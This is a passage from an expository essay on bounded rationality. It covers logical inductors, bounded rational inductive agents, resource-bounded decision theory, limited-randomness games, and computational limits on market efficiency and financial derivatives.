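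With several sentences, the demand for one ticket can depend on the prices of all the others, so it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices. If the trader would buy 0.2 tickets on a sentence at the current prices, the rule raises that sentence's price by 20p, and if the trader would sell 0.2 tickets, it lowers the price by 20p. No price may go below zero or above £1. Because strategies are continuous, a small change in the old prices makes only a small change in the new ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps a cube into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The points of the cube here are lists of prices, so the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at £1 or sells it for nothing, so it cannot profit in any world.

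One trader buys φ and "not φ" whenever their prices add up to less than £1. At 30p and 50p, it buys 0.2 tickets on each, so the rule raises the prices to 50p and 70p. The trader buys nothing at these prices, so they stay there. They are still incoherent because they add up to more than £1, and a different trader could profit by selling both tickets.

The exact solution may be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 1/2 − p² tickets on a sentence priced at p pounds stops buying at 1/√2 pounds, or 70.7106… pence. But since the strategy is continuous, any price close enough to that keeps the trader's profit tiny. The program therefore goes through every list of fractional prices until it finds one that keeps the profit within the day's limit. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 pence, and a price of 70.7 pence is close enough. The program can check each list in a finite time because a strategy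 involves only finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of true and false.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves a related result about ordinary asset prices. For every computable trader, there is a computable series of prices on which every position the trader takes loses money. The series is tailored to that trader, and another trader that computed the same prices in advance could profit from every move.

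### Two traders and one sentence

To deal with many traders, the program adds their strategies together. Suppose there are two, and both bet on φ every day. At a price of p pounds, the buyer buys 1 − p tickets and the seller sells p tickets. The buyer has a weight of 1/2 and the seller a weight of 1/4, so the combined trader buys

(1 − p)/2 − p/4 = 1/2 − 3p/4

tickets. This is zero when p is 2/3. At 66.7p, the buyer wants a third of a ticket and the seller wants to sell two-thirds of one. With the weights, each trade comes to a sixth of a ticket and the two cancel. The combined trader gains nothing, whether or not φ is true.

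The individual traders do not break even. If φ is true, the buyer makes 11.1p a day before weighting and the seller loses 22.2p. If there were no limit on the seller's losses, the buyer could win forever and the combined trader would still show no profit. The budgets prevent this by limiting how much the seller can lose.

Suppose each trader has a budget of £1, and the deductive process releases φ on day 3. The price stays at 66.7p up to and including day 4, by which time the seller has lost 88.9p. On day 5 the seller has only 11.1p left, so the program scales down its sale, and the two trades cancel at 76.4p. That uses up the seller's budget, so from day 6 only the buyer is left, and the combined trader stops buying only when the price reaches £1. The buyer has made 50p in total, which at its weight of 1/2 counts as 25p, the same as the seller's £1 loss at its weight of 1/4.

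Proofs, including the program's proof of φ, affect prices only through the budgets, by determining which worlds are plausible and therefore which traders could have lost their money. The search for prices does not use logic, and its guarantee covers even worlds that make φ and "not φ" both true.

### Budgets and the list of traders

To apply a budget, the program compares the money the trader would have left in each plausible world with the amount the day's trade would lose there. If a trader with 11.1p left could lose 22.2p, the program halves the trade. When several plausible worlds require a reduction, it applies the largest one. The reduction varies continuously with the prices, so the fixed-point argument still applies. A trader stops for good once its original trades would have used up the whole budget in a world that was plausible at the time.

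Some traders need a large budget to make a profit. The trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p a day until the proof arrives on day 10 is £4.50 down by day 9. A £1 budget would stop it after two days, but a £5 budget would not restrict it at all. The program cannot calculate in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so it includes a copy of every trader for each budget in whole pounds. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of £b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the third trader's £2 copy has a weight of 1/32. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but by any given day it can have lost only a limited amount. All budgets above that amount lead to the same trades, so the program can add those copies together in one step.

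No program can determine in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list traders as every possible pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and a program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. A program that needs n² steps is cut off under a limit of n but trades normally under a limit of n². Every pair is therefore a polynomial-time trader, and every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list. The kth trader starts trading on day k.

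### Why no trader on the list can exploit the market

The proof shows that if any trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too:

1. Suppose the kth trader exploits the market and is never as much as £b down. Its copy with a budget of £b trades without restriction, so that copy's gains have no upper limit either. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its total by only a finite amount.
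2. The copy's weight in the combined trader is small but never changes, so its weighted gains also have no upper limit.
3. The other copies cannot cancel these gains. No copy loses more than its budget, and the weighted budgets of all the copies add up to £2.
4. The combined trader's gains would therefore have no upper limit. But the program chose prices at which the combined trader gains at most 50p on day 1, 25p on day 2, 12.5p on day 3 and so on, for a total of less than £1.

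This contradiction proves that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses a similar argument for a market that settles bets through games. Its combined agent always holds as many tickets on a sentence as on its negation, so it wins as many games as it loses.

The proof also gives a limit on each trader's profit. The combined trader gains less than £1, and the other copies lose at most £2, so the kth trader can make at most 3 × 2^(k+b) pounds from day k onwards if a budget of £b is enough for it. With a £5 budget, the limit is £98,304 for the tenth trader and more than 10³⁰³ pounds for the thousandth. An agent that runs this algorithm is therefore well protected only against traders near the top of its list.

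### Why the prices take so long to compute

The algorithm has to simulate its exploiters before it sets a price, which takes more time than any of them has. No market that meets the criterion can compute its prices in polynomial time, whatever method it uses.

To see why, suppose a trader could compute the market's prices before placing an order. Continuity would then no longer protect the agent from sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". The trader could commit to buying or selling one ticket, whichever wins, because a fixed order counts as a continuous strategy. It would make at least 50p each time, and if it waited for each bet to settle before making another, it would never risk more than 50p. It would therefore exploit the market.

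Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far slower than this argument requires. With 20 sentences and prices in whole pence, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to search, and the algorithm may have to check each one in about a million worlds. The limit on the combined trader's profit also halves every day, so the search may need prices in smaller and smaller fractions of a penny.

The exact running time depends on how the program orders the traders and the fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave open. The order also determines what the agent learns early. A trader whose strategy uses a helpful arithmetic fact has no effect on prices until its turn comes, and traders that come late have tiny weights. Sentences that none of the current traders bet on have a price of zero, so early on φ and "not φ" may both have a price of zero. An agent that wanted a good price for Goldbach's conjecture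 (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) could not direct the computation towards it.

### No computable deadline for confidence

In every logical inductor, the price of each theorem eventually approaches £1, but no program can compute how long this takes for each theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by showing that such a program would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

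Suppose some program could compute a deadline for any sentence and any margin, such that if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of £1 after the deadline. To find out whether a sentence φ is a theorem, we could run two searches side by side:

- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a missed deadline. If the deadline for reaching 99p is day 5,000, for example, and the price is 97p on day 5,001, then φ is not a theorem. The search tries ever smaller margins and ever later days.

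If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof and the second never finds a missed deadline. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below £1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms cannot prove. The price then misses the deadline for some small enough margin, and the second search finds this. One search always succeeds, so we would have a method for deciding whether a sentence is a theorem. We could then solve the halting problem by applying the method to sentences of the form "this program eventually stops", provided the axioms prove only true sentences of this kind.

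The limits of the prices are also uncomputable, although a program can compute the prices for any given day. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that this difficulty is common among methods that assign probabilities to arithmetic. If a method gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, because that formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only about provable sentences. Formulas can define some probabilities that meet this weaker requirement, but programs still cannot compute them.

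### Traders with more or less time

The construction does not depend on polynomial time. To protect an agent from traders limited to linear or quadratic time, we can pair each program with a linear or quadratic limit instead. The rest of the algorithm and the proof stay the same. Each simulation takes less time, but the algorithm still has to search through lists of prices and check them in every world.

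The resulting market offers fewer guarantees. It has to learn a pattern such as "the nth program never stops" only if a trader can write down the nth sentence within the new limit. Some of the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs would also be too slow. The trader that enforces the addition law once prices have settled needs only about log n steps on day n, so even a linear limit allows it. The trader that profits from prices that never settle has to write out about 3n definitions, which takes roughly n log n steps and so fits within a quadratic limit but not a linear one. The trader that profits when the price of an undecidable sentence falls to zero takes about n³ log n steps, which exceeds both limits. A faster trader might work in its place, but the existing proofs do not contain one.

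A market that is safe from polynomial-time traders is also safe from linear-time traders, since every linear-time trader is a polynomial-time trader. It also contains a market that is safe from exponential-time traders, according to the Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. This second, slower market uses only the original market's prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth of these days is day 2^(2ⁿ). A trader that needs exponential time for its nth trade in the slower market needs only polynomial time in terms of the original day number, because 2^(2ⁿ) eventually exceeds 2^(cn) for every constant c. If such a trader could exploit the slower market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original one by making the same trades on those days and none on the others.

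The extra protection requires a long wait, with the fifth price list appearing only on day 4,294,967,296. Safety on these days also does not guarantee safety on the days between them, when prices may swing back and forth forever.

### Implementations and later versions

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical machine learning often uses the same basic idea of combining many predictors and favoring the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that traders will be similarly useful, because a trader can correct an inconsistency between two prices without being able to predict anything.

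Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm in a few files, favoring simplicity over speed. The program takes one trading algorithm from the user with each new observation instead of enumerating all possible traders. It sets prices that prevent the supplied traders from exploiting it, but it has no guarantee against traders the user never supplies.

The package's example shows how poor early prices can be. After one observation, the program prices "the sky is blue" at £1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at zero. An exploiter could sell it the first ticket and take the second for nothing, making at least £1 in every case. After the second observation, the two prices are swapped. The logical induction criterion permits both sets of prices, since bad prices on a finite number of days don't violate it.

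Another Alignment Forum post, *bounded oracle induction*, replaces the program's search through every list of prices with binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. It also sets an explicit time limit for traders and limits the number of bits considered on each turn. On turn 10, with 20 bits to consider, the post's formula allows 52 rounds of binary search. But the method leaves much of the computation to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers certain hard questions in a single step, and doesn't show how an ordinary computer could do that work.

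## From unexploitable beliefs to bounded choices

A logical inductor prices claims, but an agent also has to choose between options. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm does not make decisions and may have poor beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. An agent that relied on such beliefs could repeat the same mistake forever.

Suppose an agent chooses every day between a box that pays £5 and a box that pays £10. It uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate what each box would pay, and takes the one with the higher estimate. A rich trader bets that the £10 box, if the agent takes it, will pay nothing. This pushes the estimate for that box below £5, so the agent takes the £5 box. The bet is then void, because the agent didn't take the £10 box, and the trader can place it again the next day. Bets on the other side are void too, so no other trader can profit by correcting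 the estimate. Scott Garrabrant showed in 2017 that, with some logical inductors, such an agent keeps taking the £5.

We can find out whether a forecast was right even if we ignored it. But someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether it would have helped, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2023). A criterion for choices therefore has to make the agent try some options that it expects to be bad.

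### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes such a criterion. Each day, the agent faces a finite list of options, estimates the reward it will get, picks an option and receives a reward between £0 and £1. The theory doesn't define what the other options would have paid. The agent aims to maximize that day's reward, whatever the consequences for later days.

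The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each day, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects the hypothesis that day if the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent must take the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the actual reward minus the promised reward over the days the agent tests it.

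A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** Take the sum of the agent's estimates minus its rewards over the first T days, and divide by T. For every positive margin, this average must eventually stay below the margin.
- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it on only finitely many days, or its record on the days of rejection falls without limit.

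One test can lower a hypothesis's record by at most £1, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must test it infinitely often. The agent need not test hypotheses that promise no more than its own estimate.

Without promises, the agent could follow the hypothesis with the highest average reward in its tests, but the choice of test days could mislead it. Suppose the options are sure amounts of money. One hypothesis always picks the largest amount, and another picks the smallest amount above 50p if there is one. If the agent tests the first only on days when every amount is below 50p, and the second only on better days, the second will look superior. Promises correct for this because a hypothesis can promise 30p on a poor day and 90p on a good one.

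### A sure 40p or a digit of pi

Suppose the agent can take either a sure 40p or a ticket that pays £1 if a binary digit of pi is 1. On day t, the ticket concerns the digit in place 2ᵗ after the point. If these digits look random to the agent, the ticket pays 50p on average. Consider three hypotheses:

- The 40p hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 40p.
- The 49p hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 49p.
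- The 90p hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 90p.

The 40p hypothesis always has a record of zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must eventually keep its estimate at 40p or more. The 49p hypothesis delivers on average 1p more than it promises, so its record rises with testing, and the agent must eventually keep its estimate at 49p or more.

Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 49p a day in the long run, which requires taking the ticket on at least 90 per cent of days. Similar hypotheses that promise 49.9p, 49.99p and so on push this share to 100 per cent. The 90p hypothesis falls short by an average of 40p per test, so after 1,000 tests its record is about −£400, and the agent is allowed to keep rejecting it.

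### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

If the three hypotheses start with £1 each, the first four days go as follows. The digits of pi in places 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

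| Day | Bid of 40p hypothesis | Bid of 49p hypothesis | Bid of 90p hypothesis | Agent's choice | Reward | Winner's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40p | 49p | 90p | Ticket | 0p | 10p |
| 2 | 40p | 49p | 10p | Ticket | 0p | 51p |
| 3 | 40p | 49p | 10p | Ticket | 0p | 2p |
| 4 | 40p | 2p | 10p | Sure 40p | 40p | £1 |

The 49p hypothesis has lost its money through bad luck. If it received no more, the agent would take the sure 40p forever. The auction therefore gives every hypothesis an allowance. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, but the average daily payout to all hypotheses combined must shrink to zero. One suitable rule pays the ith hypothesis 1/(n × i²) pounds on day n. The 49p hypothesis can then eventually outbid the 40p hypothesis again, and it gains 1p on average each time it wins with a full bid.

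The auction meets both conditions. No hypothesis can go into debt, so if they all start with nothing, the winning bids can exceed the rewards by no more than the total allowance. Under the rule above, that allowance is about £24 over the first million days. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have too little money to bid what it promises. Its allowances have an infinite sum, so it must have lost the money in tests.

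The auction takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm, because the agent compares bids instead of searching for a list of prices. The agent can also ignore hypotheses that haven't yet received an allowance. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the auction takes longer only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

But the agent generally needs more time than the hypotheses are allowed. If it didn't, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and promise £1. The agent would then never test this hypothesis, even though it would reject the hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below £1.

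### Guaranteed payments and lotteries

Suppose that each day one option guarantees a certain reward, and a program in the class can identify that option and compute the guaranteed amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of these guarantees. If a hypothesis recommends the guaranteed option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount, the option always yields at least what was promised, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

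The theorem holds even if the other options depend on the agent's own program. In one example, the agent can take a sure 50p or a box that contains £1 if the agent's program chooses the 50p and is empty otherwise. An optimal agent that knew its own choice in advance would always want to switch, which is a contradiction. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the 50p almost every day.

Regret minimization, an older standard for learning, instead compares the agent's earnings with what the best hypothesis would have earned if the contents of the boxes had stayed the same. Suppose a predictor puts 75p in the left box and £1 in the right box if the agent is certain to take the left one, but 25p in each if it is certain to take the right one. Taking the left box earns 75p with a regret of 25p, while taking the right box earns 25p with no regret, so minimizing regret means earning less.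 A bounded rational inductive agent that doesn't randomize learns to take the 75p.

If an option is a lottery with independent random payoffs and an average that is easy to compute, the agent almost surely earns at least that average in the long run. The same is true of a sequence such as the digits of pi if it is random in von Mises's sense for a given time limit, meaning that no selection rule that runs within the limit picks out a subsequence with a different average. The limit has to be long enough to cover the agent's own computation as well as the hypotheses'. Otherwise, an agent that could predict the digits might test the 49p hypothesis only on days when the ticket was worthless. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version of the result for sequences on which no time-limited martingale succeeds.

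### Which money pumps remain possible

Suppose an exploiter offers an agent a money pump as a single package every day. The agent can refuse and keep 50p, or accept and end up with nothing. Refusing guarantees 50p, so the share of days on which the agent accepts shrinks to zero. This holds however much the exploiter can compute, because the agent only needs to recognize the option of refusing.

The exploiter's total profit nevertheless has no limit. Consider a hypothesis that recommends accepting and promises £1. The agent can't estimate £1 every day without overestimating, so it rejects this hypothesis infinitely often. It must then test the hypothesis infinitely often by accepting, losing 50p each time. If the agent accepts 1,000 times in the first million days and 10,000 times in the first 100 million, its total loss grows from £500 to £5,000 while its average daily loss falls by nine-tenths.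 The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited gains at limited risk for a trader, but bounded inductive rationality allows them and, in this example, requires them.

Oesterheld describes the same difference in his interview with Filan. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny budget, which hardly affects the inductor's prices, and seeing whether the trader makes money. An agent that makes decisions has to follow a hypothesis completely to test it. If it had to name the highest price it would pay for a coin-toss ticket that pays £1 if it wins, it would learn to say 50p almost every day but would still name every other price, including £1, infinitely often.

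Losses can be permanent if they come a day after the choice that causes them. Suppose that on odd days the agent can take 50p or 60p, but taking the 60p makes every option on the next day worthless. If it takes the 50p, it can take another 50p the next day. The agent learns to take the 60p and averages 30p a day, when it could have averaged 50p. The theorem about guaranteed payments doesn't help because it applies to each day's options separately, and no option guarantees a payment on the day after the agent takes the 60p.

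Cyclic preferences raise a similar problem, as with the job candidate who pays to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A. If the reward for each trade reflects only how much the candidate prefers the new contract to the old one, minus the fee, all three trades earn more than refusing. A bounded rational inductive agent with these rewards learns to keep trading. The criterion excludes the money pump only if the day's reward includes the loss.

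To handle longer plans, Oesterheld suggests having hypotheses bid for the agent's future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. But if a hypothesis has a plan for the next 100 days, a worse hypothesis might outbid it in the auction on day 50. The winner could instead own the whole plan, but this causes a problem if others can force a sale. Suppose a plan pays £15 or £5 depending on a coin toss, averaging £10. If a rival can buy it for £10 after seeing heads, the original owner gets £10 or £5 and can afford to bid only £7.50.

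### Agents that play each other

When two bounded rational inductive agents play a game repeatedly, each agent's options are its moves, and its reward depends on both agents' moves. Suppose each gets 60p if both cooperate and 20p if both defect. If only one defects, it gets £1 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem is about how often each pair of moves is played in the long run. Each player can guarantee itself some amount by choosing the single move with the best worst case. Here that move is defecting, which guarantees 20p. In the long run, each agent earns at least its guaranteed amount on average. Conversely, for any frequencies that give both players more than their guaranteed amounts on average, some pair of these agents converges to frequencies arbitrarily close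 to these. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate almost always, but they can also settle on many other patterns.

The proof depends on when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents always estimate 40p and cooperate on 95 per cent of days without testing anything. On some of the remaining days, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 40p while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises £1 earns 20p in each test, so each test lowers its record by 80p. The agent can keep rejecting it, although defecting would have earned £1 on any day when both cooperated.

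Unlike the folk theorems for repeated games, this result doesn't assume that players care about future rewards. It also doesn't predict which pattern two particular agents will learn. An agent playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the copy always makes the same move. If the hypotheses can randomize independently, or depend on something the other agent's hypotheses don't use, defecting can become profitable. Oesterheld told Filan that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were fairly simple.

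### Charging for computation

A different approach lowers an agent's payoff according to how much computation it uses. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe two lines of research in game theory. Abraham Neyman limited how much players could compute but didn't reduce their payoffs for computing, while Ariel Rubinstein reduced players' payoffs for using more complex strategies. Limiting an exploiter's computation is closer to Neyman's approach.

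*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives the example of a player who must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. If computation has a cost, the player should give up when finding the answer would cost more than $1.

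In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same idea to individual decisions. Instead of choosing an action, the agent chooses the program with the highest expected value. A program's value depends on its output and the resources it uses, such as running time. To represent uncertainty about arithmetic, the model includes "impossible" states in which, for example, a composite number is prime.

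The model can assign a dollar value to help with a computation. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination, so the attempt is worth $1,000,000. In the standard theory these digits are worthless, because they reveal nothing about the secret.

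Halpern and Pass note that apparently inconsistent decisions can be consistent once we account for the effort of computation. They cite a finding that older Harvard professors, who already had a health plan, switched to a new option much less often than new colleagues chose it. Comparing plans takes effort, and someone who is fairly happy with their current plan may reasonably not bother. Falling for a money pump might be excusable for the same reason. If discovering the cycle in its preferences would cost the job candidate $200, losing $60 to one round of trades could be reasonable. If it expected four rounds, it would stand to lose $240, so the analysis would be worth paying for.

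This defense requires the agent to know, or at least assign probabilities to, the costs and results of computations it hasn't done. Halpern and Pass's game model ignores the computation players need to find the best program, and their decision model covers only one-off choices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists their work among theories that still use probability to model unfinished computations. A bounded rational inductive agent doesn't need such probabilities in advance, but it may make poor choices for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time while it learns.

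Another approach, bounded optimality, leaves the problem to the agent's designer. Russell and Subramanian developed it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), building on I. J. Good's distinction between perfect rationality (type I) and rationality that takes into account the resources that deliberation uses (type II). An agent is boundedly optimal if no other program in a specified set would perform better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a program is generally hard to find. Their auction, by contrast, works for any list of hypotheses that a program can enumerate, but it guarantees sensible behavior only in the limit.

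## Agents safe against weaker exploiters and exposed to stronger ones

An agent can be safe from every exploiter in one class and still lose unlimited sums to an exploiter just outside it. The agent that pays £1 for each of three incompatible tickets is safe from two-ticket books but loses to a three-ticket one. On some bit sequences, every trader within a time limit fails while a slightly slower trader wins every round. Fortnow and Vohra's most computationally demanding test fails every forecaster within a given time limit.

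An agent that prices fair coin tosses at 50p is safe from traders with any amount of computation, as long as they cannot see the coin. Extra computation helps an exploiter only if the agent's prices contain a mistake that it can reveal before the bet closes. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about financial markets, where an analysis is useful only if it finishes before the market changes substantially.

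Every logical inductor has a stronger exploiter, because a trader with enough time can compute the inductor's prices in advance and win bets on sentences that refer to their own prices.

### A trader that can compute the bits

The stronger trader can also win without self-referential sentences. Suppose a public program produces an endless sequence of bits, taking n^(log₂ n) steps to produce the nth. Ticket n pays £1 if the nth bit is 1. Half the bits are ones, and the sequence looks random to every permitted strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues also permit strategies that use the market's own prices, which matters because prices can reflect computations that a trader couldn't do itself.

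A logical inductor's price for ticket n on day n then approaches 50p. MacFie notes that a constant price of one-half has the best possible worst-case accuracy unless the agent can solve the problem exactly.

A trader with slightly more than n^(log n) steps on day n can compute the bit and buy the ticket only if the bit is 1, making about 50p on each ticket. But if it buys every winning ticket, it does not count as exploiting the market. Suppose the deductive process proves the value of the nth bit only on day n^(log n). By day 1,000 it has settled only the first eight bits, and the trader holds about 500 unsettled tickets that cost about £250. In some plausible worlds all these tickets lose, and the possible loss keeps growing. The trader's computation rules out those worlds, but the definition counts them until the deductive process rules them out too.

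The trader can meet the definition by holding only one unsettled ticket at a time. It then never risks more than about 50p in the long run, and its gains have no upper limit. The gains come slowly because a ticket bought on day 10 settles only on day 2,099. The trader can speed this up by also staking its settled winnings, which roughly doubles its money each time its bets settle.

The trader without this limit also eventually collects on every ticket. An agent can therefore lose unlimited sums to a strategy that does not formally count as exploiting it.

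### Which advantages more computation would remove

An agent with as much time as this trader could compute the bits and price them correctly. It could also protect itself from larger combinations of bets by checking larger groups of its own prices. A thousand sentences form about 42 billion groups of up to four, which a computer can still check. But a trader with even more time, or a Dutch book with even more bets, could defeat the improved agent.

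*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* points out that a market can be efficient for gamblers with a fixed amount of memory but not for more powerful ones. For example, suppose a random series of price moves is always followed by a bell and then the same moves in reverse order, and each series is longer than the last. A gambler with a fixed memory eventually cannot store the whole series, while one with unlimited memory can win every bet on the reversed moves.

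A trapdoor is harder to overcome. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. As in the factoring bet, the seller made the number by multiplying its factors, so only the seller can estimate what the contract is worth. A buyer with unlimited computation could remove this advantage by factoring the number, but no known method makes that feasible.

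An exploiter can also study a particular opponent. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, analyse a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins £1 from the other if the choices match and loses £1 if they differ. A player needs a fresh random bit every round to be completely safe.

Suppose a player has only 60 random bits for 100 rounds, and the opponent knows the player's program. The opponent lists the 2⁶⁰ sequences the program could play. In each round it predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences make, then crosses out the sequences the actual move rules out. When the list divides evenly, the round is a fair bet, but half the sequences disappear. After 60 such rounds only one sequence is left, and the opponent wins the remaining 40 rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that uneven divisions do not help the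 player, so the opponent wins at least £40 on average.

Forty more random bits would protect the player from this opponent, but more computation would not. If the opponent is limited to polynomial time, the player may be able to stretch a few random bits with a pseudorandom generator. Budinich and Fortnow show that this can keep both players close to equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. If they don't exist, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), a polynomial-time opponent can profit from any polynomial-size strategy that uses fewer random bits than there are rounds. Under plausible assumptions, a player can also substitute running time for randomness, and avoid losing much with only about log n random bits if it may use more time than its opponent.

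### Markets that are efficient for traders with short memories

Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit from that information. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, propose always defining efficiency relative to traders' resources. The same market may be efficient for a day trader but profitable for a hedge fund with more computing power.

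In the model, the price of a single good rises or falls each day in a repeating pattern. A trader with memory m sees only the last m price changes and predicts whether the price will rise or fall next. Its gain is the average number of correct predictions minus wrong ones per repetition of the pattern. The market is efficient for memory m if no such trader has a positive gain.

For every m, some market is efficient for traders who remember the last m price changes but not for those who remember m + 1. For m = 2, suppose that in each block of four days the first three daily changes are random, each +1 or −1, and the fourth is their product. Knowing the last two changes doesn't help a trader predict the next one. A trader who remembers three can multiply them to predict the fourth correctly every time, and so gains 1 every four days.

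*Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* reports a similar effect in a simulated market, a game in which players repeatedly join one of two groups and those in the smaller group win. When the players used strategies with a memory of four rounds, the record of winning groups was not random, but no strategy with a memory of four rounds or fewer could use it to predict the next winning group.

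Hasanhodzic and colleagues also let trades affect the market. A correct prediction moves that day's price change one unit closer to zero, and a wrong one moves it one unit further away. A trader with too little memory can keep making the same mistake and turn an ordinary rise into a bubble. In one of their examples, a bubble forms when the trader remembers two price changes but not when it remembers three.

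Weak traders can also make the market more profitable for strong ones. To prove this, Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a pattern with two similar halves. Each half contains a change of size 30 and ends with a change of size 1. A trader with a long memory can predict the direction of both large changes. The last change in each half also depends on earlier ones, but the rule reverses in the second half. A trader who can't tell the halves apart therefore does no better than chance on these last changes.

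Now suppose a trader with a short memory goes first. It can predict only the large change in the first half, and its trade reduces that change from 30 to 29. A long-memory trader that goes second can tell the halves apart because the large change in the second half is still 30. It can then predict both of the last changes as well, so its gain rises from 2 to 4. If another long-memory trader had gone first, both large changes would have shrunk to 29 and the second trader's gain would have stayed at 2.

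An agent that lets weak exploiters correct its prices may therefore become more exposed to strong ones. This result depends on traders taking turns. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend that assumption by saying that some popular strategies are updated only once a month, but they offer no evidence about how often real markets behave this way.

### Bad mortgages hidden in derivatives

Arora and colleagues study a seller who bundles mortgages into derivatives, which are contracts whose payouts depend on other assets. Some classes of mortgage are bad and always default. The seller knows which classes are bad, but buyers know only roughly how many there are.

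Suppose each derivative covers 100 mortgages from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of them default. In the simplest version of the model, a good mortgage defaults half the time. A derivative then fails to pay about 0.1 per cent of the time if it has no bad mortgages, 0.2 per cent if it has two, and 45 per cent if it has 30.

If 30 bad mortgages are spread evenly over 15 derivatives, the expected number of failures is about 0.02. If the seller puts them all in one derivative, the expected number rises to almost 0.5, even though the buyers hold the same mortgages. A seller with thousands of derivatives can rig hundreds of them this way, chosen at random. Arora and colleagues call the rigged group a booby trap.

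A buyer with unlimited computation can detect the trap without knowing which mortgages are bad. The rigged derivatives draw heavily on the same few classes, so the buyer can check every set of classes for more overlap than an honest random grouping would produce. This is a version of the densest-subgraph problem, and no known polynomial-time method detects traps of the sizes Arora and colleagues consider. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the seller cheated even after they see which mortgages defaulted.

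Suppose there are four times as many classes as derivatives and each derivative covers 1,600 mortgages. If we ignore constant factors, derivatives reduce the cost of the bad mortgages to about a tenth of what it would be without them, provided buyers can rule out a trap. When buyers cannot, a trap can raise the cost to about twice what it would be without derivatives. Derivatives that pay a reduced sum after many defaults, instead of nothing, are less vulnerable, but a trap still increases the cost.

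The seller's profit is an average over many derivatives, so this is not a Dutch book. The model is simple, and its hardness assumption is unproven. Arora and colleagues argue that more realistic models would probably make pricing harder, since pricing is hard even when buyers know exactly how defaults occur.

### Separate buying and selling prices

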